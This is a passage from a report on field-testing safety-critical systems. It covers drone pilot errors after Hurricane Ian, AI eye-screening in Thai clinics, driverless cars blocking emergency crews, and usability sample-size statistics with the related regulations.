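Murphy attributes much of this to lack of sleep, since the equipment and missions had hardly changed from the days before. That is plausible, but no rested crews did the same work for comparison.

The most detailed record comes from Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres) examines the logs of 34 missions flown by experienced pilots in the first four days. The logs contain 51 human errors, and only three missions had none. Four missions failed and 27 delivered their data late or in poorer condition, but no error damaged a drone.

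By the usual standards of flight safety, then, the operation went well. The trouble was mostly on the ground:

| Phase of the mission | Errors | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 13 | The pilot didn't set the drone to record where it had flown. |
| Flight | 3 | A squad surveyed an area that nobody had asked for. |
| After landing | 35 | The squad labelled its files wrongly. |

Wrong file names meant that the incident commanders got some of the images too late for their evening planning, when they decided where to send people next. The squads all came back in the late afternoon, and two data managers had to work out where each batch of images came from and rename it by hand.

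Three of the four failed missions failed because a software fault tilted the camera the wrong way after take-off. The drone then flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping. Each failure meant losing a day over an area that incident commanders badly wanted to see. The pilots could have noticed from the camera view on their displays that it wasn't pointing straight down. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the pilots trusted the whole system because the navigation was working. On the fourth failed mission, the squad forgot to switch on recording and didn't notice afterwards that it had no data.

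The squads made labelling errors despite their training. Every squad had attended an exercise or a deployment within the past year that taught the procedures, the task force leader reviewed them on arrival, and each squad received a written reminder with its mission. Procedural errors still increased over the four days. Murphy and colleagues suggest that squads slipped back into the routines of their own agencies, perhaps because they were tired. For example, a police squad that normally streams live video to officers outside a building has little reason to check a recording before leaving.

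These numbers are a minimum. Two of the researchers were the data managers, who mostly recorded what they could see when the files came in, so they would have missed mistakes in the air that didn't affect the data. Asking the pilots questions while files were copying didn't work either. The pilots complained to the task force leader that the data managers were wasting their time.

"Human error" is also too broad a label here, because three of the 51 errors began with a software fault. The pilots' error was failing to spot the fault and fly again with another program. Murphy reports that during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a manufacturer issued a compulsory update that introduced a dangerous bug. Pilots can be trained to check the camera view, but a warning that the camera is pointing the wrong way would help on every mission, including those flown by tired pilots.

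### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

The best-known case of an AI system that did well in the laboratory but struggled in use is Google's software for examining photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. On existing collections of photographs, it performed about as well as specialists, catching more than 90% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and clearing more than 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes later observations of nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

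In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to judge. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils for clearer photographs. Nurses were annoyed when the software rejected a slightly blurred picture that they could read themselves, and the patient then had to travel to a specialist. Slow connections also held up the queue. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 people that day instead of the expected 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, because an immediate referral could mean a long journey to a hospital.

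A larger trial in Thailand, which overlapped in time with the observations, found that the software accurately read the photographs it accepted. *Real-time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software had a sensitivity of 91% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the specialists who read the same images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The software therefore stayed accurate when it moved from the laboratory to the clinic, but laboratory testing had not measured how many patients would get a usable photograph or what would happen to those who didn't.

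### Five kinds of missed failure

The failures in these records fall into five kinds. The last column of the table is a judgement made in hindsight, because nobody ran those tests.

| Kind of failure | Example | What exposed it | Cheaper test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Many clinic rooms were too bright for good eye photographs. | Live operation | Running the software on an ordinary month of the clinics' own photographs |
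| Handover between people and machine | Pilots didn't notice that software had tilted the camera the wrong way. | Live operation | A simulator session with the same fault planted |
| Team communication | Two groups of bystanders couldn't tell which of them a drone was addressing. | A field exercise, in the Zurich trials | Acting out the instruction with two groups in a car park |
| Organisational routine | Trained squads labelled disaster data in their own way. | Live operation | An exercise over several days that checks when usable data reaches the commander |
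| Use nobody planned | The noise of a search drone affected the people it was looking for. | Live operation | None, until someone had reported it |

Expert sessions can expose some environmental and communication failures much earlier than field use does. In South Bend, firefighters with only a prototype in a meeting room foresaw that radio messages could be lost and that rescuers on the bank could cause false alarms. A nurse could quickly have told Google's engineers that the screening room had no blinds. But the engineers would have had to ask about the room, since nurses who have always worked in a bright room may not think of the light as a problem.

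Handover failures are harder to raise in conversation because people don't know how they will behave when a machine seems to be working. The developers in South Bend learned about the misplaced throttle from a crash. A simulator is well suited to testing for these failures once someone has thought of the fault.

Any designer can easily overlook organisational routines. The river-search scenarios end with the rescue, so nobody has a reason to ask who will label the video afterwards. Usability researchers have mostly neglected these routines too. According to *Three Contexts for Evaluating Organizational Usability*, fewer than 10% of the research papers in the first 12 volumes of the *Journal of Usability Studies* evaluated anything in its place of use, and only about half of those dealt with organisational questions. Exercises can also miss routines. The squads at Hurricane Ian had practised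 the correct procedure but dropped it during long days of real work.

A feature can also work as designed but not fit operators' routines. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) reports that rescuers in Boulder, Colorado, rarely used their drones' automatic search patterns. The patterns took too long to set up, and they covered a field and a ditch in the same way, although a missing person is more likely to be sheltering in the ditch. In the mountains, they couldn't follow the changing height of the ground. A laboratory test of how evenly the drone covered a rectangle would not have revealed these problems.

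The Boulder records also contain the clearest examples of unplanned effects. One missing person heard the drone, roused themselves and called for help. A fugitive heard one at night and may have escaped because of the warning. In another search, suspects stayed in a ditch because they thought the drone could see them, and a police dog team found them there. A laboratory noise test would have measured the drone's volume correctly but revealed none of these effects. Driverless taxis have caused similar surprises at emergency scenes.

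The number of rows in the table is not evidence that live operation exposes most failures. The examples come from different machines, and the disaster logs leave out every failure that developers had already fixed because a laboratory test or an expert caught it earlier. Measuring the share each method catches would require recording every failure found in one system, and how it was found, from the first sketch through years of use.

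### When a better laboratory test would have been enough

Testing before deployment could have exposed several of the failures found in the field. *Flexible Hardware Configurations for Studying Mobile Usability* gives the sensible rule that researchers can stage interruptions, one-handed use and walking in a laboratory if they know about them in advance. By that rule, running the early ground robots continuously on rubble for days could have exposed their failures without a building collapse. Any test that started with the settings from a previous job could have revealed the Kilauea drone's leftover altitude limit. Google could have estimated early how many photographs its software would reject by asking the Thai clinics for a random sample that included bad ones.

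Testing a physical machine indoors is sometimes enough to reveal problems that simulation missed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping debris in space, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. Some of the requirements looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests with physical hardware on the ground showed gaps.

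A team can use ride-alongs and interviews to identify many conditions in advance, as the ward study did for the mock ward, and these methods cost far less than a full exercise. The team can then turn each surprise that still occurs in the field into a laboratory test. For example, someone who has read the Hurricane Ian logs can tilt a simulated camera without telling the pilot, time how long the pilot takes to notice, and then repeat the test with a crew at the end of a night shift.

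## Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Unlike a drone, which a fire department can choose whether to buy, a driverless taxi can turn up at a fire without the department having any say. The firefighters there don't operate the taxi and may not know what it will do next. Many conflicts between driverless cars and emergency crews became known only after companies had put the cars on public streets.

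The San Francisco fire department kept the best-known early record. In an August 2023 presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, city officials counted about 50 written reports of interference since January. Driverless cars had blocked fire engines at station doors or on the way to emergencies, driven into firefighting operations, and hit or nearly hit people and equipment. The two main companies, Waymo and Cruise, did not disclose their own counts. A journalist later obtained the department's memos, and Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* counts at least 68 incidents in them, including some that only worried the crews.

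Over seven months, firefighters had filed about one report for every ten of the nearly 500 self-driving cars on the city's streets each day. The true number of conflicts was probably higher, since a crew that loses 20 seconds behind a stopped car may not report it.

The damage from the delays is harder to assess. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said in KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023) that a fire can double in size in one minute. But two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay would probably have made no difference to one badly hurt crash victim, who died.

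### The same conflicts in 2026

By July 2026, Waymo was running driverless cars in 11 US cities, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Two incidents in Texas that spring drew wide attention.

On 1 March a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. Minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger stopped in the middle of a street. It blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to an ambulance commander's testimony to city council committees, reported by The Austin Chronicle. An officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speaker system and the car then moved into a parking garage, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026). This took less than two minutes from the officer's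 arrival, and officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the encounter had not significantly hindered the response.

On 28 May a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment complex killed three people. As fire engines approached, a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, found an empty Waymo car sideways across the road. He urged the car to move, contacted Waymo's support staff and drove it aside himself after they unlocked it remotely, according to Audacy's *Dallas County deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks*. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the car blocked the road for more than three minutes. Waymo said the car had been completing a turn and yielding.

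San Francisco officials complained of "backsliding" after earlier improvements. The head of the fire department said Waymo cars were frequently blocking station exits again, according to AI Directory's April 2026 summary, *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*.

On 8 July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told them that over several months the agency had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

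Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He asked companies to direct their resources to the problem immediately and to bring solutions to meetings with the agency by the end of the month, but he did not ask them to develop those solutions with responders. He warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against companies that left significant safety concerns unaddressed.

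The letter contains no figures, and Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that it names no company or incident. The letter therefore can't show whether a typical car causes more trouble than in 2023 or there are just more cars. The blog Live in the Future counted at least ten publicly documented incidents in the first half of 2026, but that number isn't comparable with one fire department's internal reports.

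Still, three years earlier, San Francisco's reports had described every kind of interference in Morrison's letter. By 2026, discovering that a driverless car might block a fire engine no longer required a field exercise. The companies had to fix this known failure and keep it fixed as they changed their software and moved into new cities.

### Driving into a closed scene

The earlier question, whether anyone could have found these failures before launch, has a different answer for each of them.

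A city can tell companies about a planned road closure in advance. At a fire, the street closes bit by bit as crews arrive, so the car has to detect from its sensors that it should stay away. In San Francisco, a Waymo car crept towards a charged hose (one full of pressurised water) inside a cordoned-off scene, according to a radio report carried by KALW (2023). A Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose lying in the street outside a fire station. A Zoox car entered a fire scene obscured by smoke on 20 June 2026, according to Live in the Future.

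A driverless car's software may fail to detect a fire hose, or it may detect a low object and treat it as safe to drive over. Better sensors could help with the first problem, but the second requires someone to tell the developers that there are people at both ends of the hose and that a firefighter inside the building may depend on the water.

A ride-along is probably the cheapest way to find this out. An engineer who spent a few weeks with an engine company would see how much happens in the street before anyone puts out a cone, and could then reproduce each arrangement on a test track. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident over a map, would be less reliable because firefighters step over hoses every working day and may not think to mention them, just as the Thai nurses might not have mentioned their bright screening rooms.

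After driverless cars arrived in Austin, police worked with the companies on a partial remedy called geofencing, which means programming a car's map so that it stays out of a defined area. An Austin lieutenant told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that this covered hospitals, schools, police and fire stations, and special events, because the cars freeze when officers close a street unexpectedly. Geofencing can keep cars away from known sites such as fire stations, but not from a fire that has just been reported.

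### Stopping in front of a fire engine

When a driverless car is unsure what to do, it usually stops. Understanding AI describes this as a bias towards inaction. The bias is sensible in most traffic, because a stationary car rarely kills anybody. Texas law requires that a car whose driving system fails can reach a "minimal risk condition", which in practice generally means a safe stop. But a car that stops gently on a narrow street with a fire engine behind it can meet its specification and still delay a rescue. The drone that flies home and abandons a sailor at sea fails in the same way.

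A tabletop exercise would have been useful here. The company's engineers, a fire officer and a dispatcher could have placed a stopped car on a street map, on the narrowest street near a fire station, and asked what each of them would do next. The fire officer would presumably have objected to the stopped car almost immediately.

An emergency manager might also ask how many cars could stop at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, more than a thousand Waymo cars were stuck for at least a few minutes at junctions without working traffic lights, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. A ride-along would almost certainly not have revealed this, since few crews see a citywide power cut in any given month.

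The exercise would expose the problem but not show how to fix it. The car could reverse, mount the pavement or pull into a driveway, but any of these could injure a firefighter on foot whom it had failed to detect. Fire crews may prefer that the car stay still so they can drive round it, rather than move unpredictably. On a street too narrow to pass, they would want it to move. Choosing well requires both the firefighters' knowledge of how crews move around a scene and the engineers' knowledge of how reliably the car detects people.

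### Moving the car by hand

In Dallas, Banda had to get a response from Waymo's staff, identify himself, wait for them to unlock the car, get in and drive. The staff asked for his name, badge number and agency, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Vehicle Blocked Firefighters' Route During Deadly Dallas Apartment Explosion*. Each step has a good reason. Without the identity check, for example, anyone could take a car by claiming to be a police officer. But together the steps take time, and Austin officials have said it sometimes took up to three minutes just to reach a remote agent.

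One of San Francisco's reports from 2023 describes a Waymo car that stopped behind a fire engine reversing into its station. A firefighter pounded on the window, which rolled down, and the company's remote attendant told the firefighter that neither of them could move the car. The window rolled up again during the conversation, and the engine had to drive round the block.

A joint drill would have been the best way to find these delays, provided it included the companies' remote staff. Responders in full gear would approach a stopped car on a noisy street, and remote staff on an ordinary shift would take their call without warning. Someone would time how long it took until the road was clear. A demonstration in a car park, with a company employee beside the vehicle, could teach firefighters how to open the door and still not reveal that the call takes three minutes. The results might also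 differ between companies. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the remote assistants of driverless-car companies, found that their standards and qualifications vary widely.

Tesla's Cybercab makes the last step harder because it has no steering wheel, so a responder who has to move it must use controls on the touchscreen. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the objections of Matthew McElearney, a chief in the Austin Fire Department. He objects that the screen needs power, limits the car's speed and takes some training or "finesse". He also says it may not work for someone wearing gloves or covered in dust or sweat, or if a crash has damaged the car. He worried that a responder might try to roll the car slowly with their fingertips, "and then it zigs when it's supposed to zag". McElearney has concerns about Waymo and Zoox cars too,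 and wants federal regulators to require a steering wheel instead of leaving the decision to manufacturers.

These are one officer's concerns, not measurements, but they would be easy to check. Tesla or the fire department could ask twenty firefighters in wet gloves to move a Cybercab ten metres, then compare their times and errors with those for a car with a steering wheel. The test should include a car with a dead battery, which a crew might still be able to push and steer if it had a steering wheel. A steering wheel would not help with a locked door or a slow identity check. Controls that are easy to reach could also let passengers drive the car, and Wilkins's publication had earlier reported that this happened by accident in a Cybercab with an on-screen joystick.

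### What companies did with responders before launch

A system can fail even when responders helped to design it, so the failures don't show that companies ignored them. There is good evidence that companies involved responders before launch, mostly through training. Waymo's outreach team typically gives police, fire and ambulance crews hands-on demonstrations before it opens a service to the public, according to FireRescue1. The company says it has trained more than 35,000 responders. In 2026 it launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices.

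Cruise was slower in Austin, where it was already operating when it made cars available for a training session on 20 September 2023. City officials had spent the summer trying to arrange one. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) quotes a written complaint to the company from McElearney, then a training captain: "frankly you don't respond in a timely manner".

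Companies also publish interaction plans, which tell responders how to deal with a particular vehicle. The Texas Department of Public Safety's page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies on 27 February 2026, two days before the Austin shooting. Waymo's plan was among them. A plan is useful to an officer who has read it, but few patrol officers could be expected to remember all 18 in an emergency.

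Through training and plans, companies mostly teach responders. Participatory design also requires companies to learn from responders, early enough to change the car. The accounts from Waymo, GHSA and Austin describe responders learning how the cars behave, but not helping to decide how long a stopped car should wait or what proof of identity should unlock it, although companies may have discussed such things privately. What a company teaches responders can also be wrong. Austin police complained that Waymo cars often failed to respond to officers' hand signals, despite what the company had told them.

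The case for involving responders earlier rests partly on advice given before the San Francisco reports. In April 2020, the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) white paper *CAV Needs Specific to Emergency Response* (2020) called for responders, transport agencies and manufacturers to identify the risks together. GHSA (2024) later brought responder organisations and carmakers into discussions, but these were about what training responders needed.

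Companies have changed their cars and services in response to problems. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Transport Topics (2026) reports. San Francisco officials have spoken of backsliding, which implies that there had been real improvements. Nobody has explained publicly why the problems returned, but testing every new software version against past incidents could help to prevent them from recurring.

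The companies' wider safety record also counts in their favour. PERF (2025) found encouraging signs on safety, and San Francisco police told its researchers that the arrangement was working, though with some difficulty. Fewer crashes could easily save more lives than are lost because of blocked ambulances. But crash statistics don't include cars that simply stop in front of ambulances, so a company with an excellent crash record can still have this problem.

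### The Texas rules

On 28 May 2026, the day of the Dallas explosion, Texas began requiring companies that carry passengers or goods in cars without a human driver to hold a state authorisation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the rules as a consequence of robotaxis blocking responders. That is only partly plausible, because the legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, before the Austin shooting and the Dallas explosion. Austin had been struggling with Cruise cars since 2023, but the statement of purpose in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) concerns the employment status of lorry drivers and doesn't mention emergency scenes. The 2026 incidents are still evidence of what the rules will have to deal with.

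Texas law requires a company to give the state's public safety department a plan explaining how emergency workers should interact with its vehicles, and then certify to the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has done so. The Department of Motor Vehicles must approve any complete and compliant application, and the authorisation doesn't expire. Operating without authorisation is an offence for each day it continues. The law doesn't require emergency workers to help write the plan or try it out, so a company can comply without holding any drills.

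The state's power to intervene is also narrow. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police, says the department may act on a safety complaint only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that blocks the only access road to a burning building might meet that test, but one that delays an ambulance for two minutes, with no effect on a patient that officials can identify, might not.

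Even in a serious case, the department must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the fault. If the department suspends the authorisation and the company requests a hearing, the hearing must take place within 60 days of the final decision, or the authorisation is automatically reinstated. These protections stop officials from closing a service over one viral video, but they also mean that responders who report dangerous vehicle behaviour may keep encountering it for months.

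City fire departments have even less influence. California and Texas regulate driverless cars at state level, so a local chief can generally only ask a company to change something. In Bjerknes and Bratteteig's terms, the chief participates but has little influence. Some responders have concluded that objections are effective only before the cars arrive. FireRescue1's *Former FDNY commissioner urges N.Y. to block driverless cars over safety fears* (2026) reports that Salvatore Cassano, a former New York City fire commissioner, urged New York State in October 2026 to keep the cars off its streets. At federal level, a bill introduced in late July would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how the cars interact with responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

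### Asking responders now

In November 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were recruiting responders for an anonymous five-to-eight-minute survey about working around driverless cars. The results could help shape vehicle design, policy and coordination with emergency services, according to FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026). The survey is open to police, fire, ambulance and traffic staff, particularly in cities where Waymo and Zoox operate. Respondents do not need to have encountered a driverless car on a call (Cedar News, *What's it like to respond around autonomous vehicles?*, 2026).

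The anonymous survey has no findings yet. In an earlier national survey, *Do first responders trust connected and automated vehicles (CAVs)?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked responders about trust at a time when driverless taxis were running in very few places. Many more responders can now describe encounters with them. Anonymity should help responders admit breaking a window or ignoring the company's plan.

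Open recruitment will probably attract people who have an incident to report, so the survey is better suited to discovering kinds of conflict than to estimating how often they occur. The researchers should report the answers of people who have encountered a driverless car separately from those of people who have only seen the videos. The eight-minute survey is too short to reconstruct an incident, but the researchers could use it to find responders willing to go through one in a longer interview, using the radio log and the car's recording.

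## How many participants are enough, and what regulators ask for

The prototype tests involved two Danish sergeants, six building-site drone pilots and ten Swedish rescue pilots. Whether such small groups are enough depends on how many people each problem affects, and on whether the team wants to find problems or measure how often they occur.

### The discovery formula

Suppose a confusing symbol on the drone commander's screen misleads a proportion p of firefighters. A firefighter picked at random gets past it without trouble with probability 1 − p. If the participants are independent, meaning that one person's result doesn't affect anyone else's, the chance that two people both get past it is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that n people all get past it is (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one person runs into the problem, so the chance of discovering it is:

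1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users the problem affects (p) | Participants (n) | Chance that at least one exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 95% |

The popular advice that five users are enough comes from the top row. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen got 0.31 by averaging several studies of ordinary software. In *What's the Minimum Number of Users for a Usability Test?*, a post for medical software companies, Eidel (2020) calls five a "somewhat unwritten rule" and warns readers not to take it too literally.

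Some researchers still rely on similar figures for safety-critical devices. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* tested a pump with 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, China, and cited earlier findings that five to eight participants detect 80% to 90% of problems. A test with 12 nurses has only a 46% chance of revealing a problem that affects one nurse in 20.

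A team can also choose the chance of discovery it wants and calculate how many participants it needs. Because the number of participants, n, is an exponent, the calculation uses logarithms, as MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* explains. For a 95% chance of exposing a problem that affects one person in 100, the team needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, or 299 people after rounding up, which is more drone commanders than most fire departments could find.

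Independence is also hard to achieve in a fire department. Ten firefighters who learned from the same instructor may share habits, and if they watch each other use the prototype, the later ones will avoid the earlier ones' mistakes. In either case, the team learns less than the formula predicts.

### Why averages mislead

If every problem had the same p, the formula would also give the share of all problems that a team should expect to find. But p varies from problem to problem, and using its average in the formula overestimates that share.

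If half the problems in a prototype each affect 50% of users and the other half each affect 2%, five participants should find 97% of the common problems but only 10% of the rare ones, or 53% overall. Using the average p of 0.26, the formula predicts 78%. The error grows with 15 participants, when the formula predicts 99% but the true figure is only 63%, because the extra participants mostly run into the common problems again. Estimates of p from a small pilot test also tend to be too high, since the pilot reveals mainly the common problems.

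Designers of safety-critical systems can't ignore rare problems, because a setting that misleads one commander in 50 during a rescue may do more harm than a badly placed button that annoys everyone.

Schmettow and colleagues (2013), in *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?*, tested a prototype pump with 34 users. Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein, so a nurse who enters the wrong rate can kill the patient. They fitted a statistical model that lets p vary between problems and allows for problems no user has encountered yet, and it matched the data much better than earlier models did. The test found a smaller share of the problems than much of the literature would predict. The estimates were unstable at small and moderate sample sizes, partly because the users differed so much from one another.

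Vos's 2011 thesis, *Quantitative and Efficient Usability Testing in High Risk System Development*, appears to describe the same test. Vos estimated that 34 participants had found about 80% of the pump's problems, less than the 85% that Nielsen's rule predicts for five participants. The estimate rose to 90% when Vos removed observations that seemed not to be real problems. Both percentages depend on a model's estimate of how many problems remained undiscovered.

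Schmettow and colleagues recommend against fixing the number of participants in advance. A team using their "late control" strategy re-estimates the number of undiscovered problems as the test goes on, and stops when it has probably found enough of the total. The estimate depends heavily on how many problems only one participant has encountered, because if there are many, there are probably others that nobody has encountered yet.

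The strategy makes sense for a drone project, but it requires a fire department to promise more people than the team may need. It also works badly with the first few participants, when the estimates vary most.

Another way to set the number is to weigh the cost of more testing against the cost of the errors it might prevent. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* applied this method to a needle-free injector for adrenaline. After the first 20 participants, the calculated optimum was 100. The calculation counts losses to the manufacturer. A fire department using this method would have to count its own losses, including the death of a victim, which could make the number much higher.

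### What a clean session proves

Suppose ten firefighters each use the prototype once and nobody makes a dangerous mistake. If the true failure rate were 26%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the team can therefore rule out only failure rates above 26%. With 15 failure-free trials the limit falls to 18%, and with 299 it falls to 1%. For larger samples, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of failure-free trials.

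Ten clean runs by the same pilot provide some evidence about that pilot but very little about other pilots, so they don't count as ten independent trials.

A team needs fewer participants if it triggers the rare event instead of waiting for it. Suppose a drone loses its radio link in one mission out of 100, and 30% of commanders then recall the wrong drone. Both happen in 0.3% of missions, so a team would need to run 998 ordinary missions for a 95% chance of seeing the error once. If the team cuts the link in every test, nine commanders are enough. This is the main statistical argument for planting faults in a simulator, as the South Bend researchers did with lost links and mislabelled controllers.

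However, participants who expect trouble may react faster than they would on a quiet evening. The team also has to convert the result into a failure rate for real missions. If three of the nine commanders recall the wrong drone, the failure rate after a lost link is about 33%. If flight logs show that links are lost in 1% of missions, multiplying the two rates gives a failure in about 0.33% of missions. This estimate is rough, because three failures out of nine are compatible with a failure rate after a lost link of anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

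The cause of a mistake often matters more to a design team than its frequency, because a failure rate alone doesn't show what to change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats this kind of testing as mainly qualitative. Its guidance gives a hypothetical example in which three participants begin flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they explain that the options on the display confused them. Two others who made no mistake also say the options are confusing, and all five suggest improvements. The manufacturer changes the display, tests it again and sees no more errors.

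The FDA does not accept a pass rate as proof of safety, according to *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, slides by Israelski, a human-factors director at the drug company AbbVie. One unacceptable target is that 90% of first-time users with minimal training will program a pump in under five minutes. Small samples make such targets easy to meet by luck. If 14 of 15 people succeed, the observed success rate is 93%, but the true rate could be as low as 72%. The pass rate also doesn't show whether the one failure was a minor error or a fatal dose.

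A fire chief deciding whether to put drones into service needs to know how often the drones and their operators fail. The drones' failure rate has to come from thousands of simulated flights, and the operators' from long records of supervised use.

### What the rules ask for

Some of the most detailed official advice on testing with users is for medical devices. It doesn't apply to rescue drones, but a drone team can borrow from it. The current US version is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which revises a 2016 text. The table compares it with two international standards and the European Union's AI Act.

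| Document | What it asks for | Minimum number of users | Must users share in design decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance (revised August 2026) | Representative users test the final design. | 15 from each distinct group, as a recommendation | No |
| IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), for medical devices | The manufacturer evaluates the user interface during development and at the end. | None | No |
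| ISO 9241-210 (2019), for interactive systems in general | Designers involve users throughout the project. | None | No, but it is one of the recognised ways to involve them |
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for high-risk systems | The provider manages risks, tests the system and makes human oversight possible. | None | No, but it encourages voluntary participation |

The figure of 15 comes from the 2016 text. FDA's list of changes for 2026, as the consultancy Research Collective reports it, covers definitions, documentation and a deleted appendix, but not sample size. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also reports that the agency's core expectations for testing haven't changed.

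The FDA asks for 15 people from each group whose tasks or abilities differ enough to affect how they use the device. For the river search, drone commanders, incident commanders, boat crews and battery technicians would probably count as four groups, which would mean 60 people. Company employees shouldn't take part unless they are the only users. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, before the test, because people forget what they learn. The test must cover rare situations if a mistake in them could cause serious harm.

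The figure of 15 participants is based on a 2003 experiment in which Laura Faulkner observed 60 people using a piece of software and then drew random samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. These percentages leave out any problem that none of the 60 people encountered, and a problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of not appearing in a group of 60. The guidance lists the assumptions behind the usual sample-size formulas, including a known and fixed probability that a user will encounter a problem, and states that none of them "reflects the real world", but it still gives 15 as a practical minimum.

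These are recommendations, and how much evidence a company sends to FDA depends on the device. At a July 2026 event on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained a system of three categories. A company that improves a detection algorithm but leaves the screen unchanged needs to submit only a short statement. A company that replaces an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a touchscreen needs to submit a full report with a new user test. The categories determine only what a company submits, so a company that submits no test results may still have had to run a test. The officials added that separate quality rules require manufacturers to include usability requirements among the inputs to a design.

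The testing FDA asks for isn't participatory design, because the manufacturer makes every decision. But FDA does limit how the manufacturer can respond to users' mistakes. If a test exposes a flaw that could hurt someone, and a redesign could reduce the risk, the company can't simply promise to fix it in the next version. It also can't rely on extra training or a new warning label unless it shows that these work. A nurse in such a test may therefore change the product more than a firefighter whose suggestions a developer is free to ignore.

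IEC 62366-1 similarly requires manufacturers to identify the situations in which a mistake with the device could cause harm, and then evaluate whether the finished interface is safe in them. It lets them choose how many participants to test. Its companion report, IEC 62366-2, uses the discovery formula and calls for at least ten users, according to *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy*, a study of a new syringe tested with nurses. Testing ten users gives a 95% chance of finding a problem only if it affects at least 26% of people.

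ISO 9241-210 comes closest to participatory design. One of its principles is that users are involved throughout design and development, whether by taking part in designing, supplying information or evaluating proposals. A company could therefore follow the standard with interviews and usability tests while making all the decisions itself. A fire department that wants its firefighters to share in decisions would have to say so in its contract, ideally by naming those decisions.

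The EU AI Act is the least specific about who takes part. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life and testing against metrics set in advance. Providers must also consider how much knowledge and training they can expect the organisations using the system to have. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires providers to involve the people who will oversee the system in its design, or even to have them try it. A provider could fit a stop button without finding out that a commander with two radios can't reach it in time. The Act's preamble suggests involving experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and Article 95 includes stakeholder participation among the aims of voluntary codes of conduct.

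The Act leaves most rules for drones to EU aviation law, but its high-risk list includes software that sets the order in which crews are sent to emergencies.

### Randomised trials of outcomes

A system can pass all these tests and still not help rescuers find anyone sooner. To learn whether it helps, researchers have to compare searches with and without it, and assign the teams at random so that the fitter or more experienced searchers don't all end up in one group.

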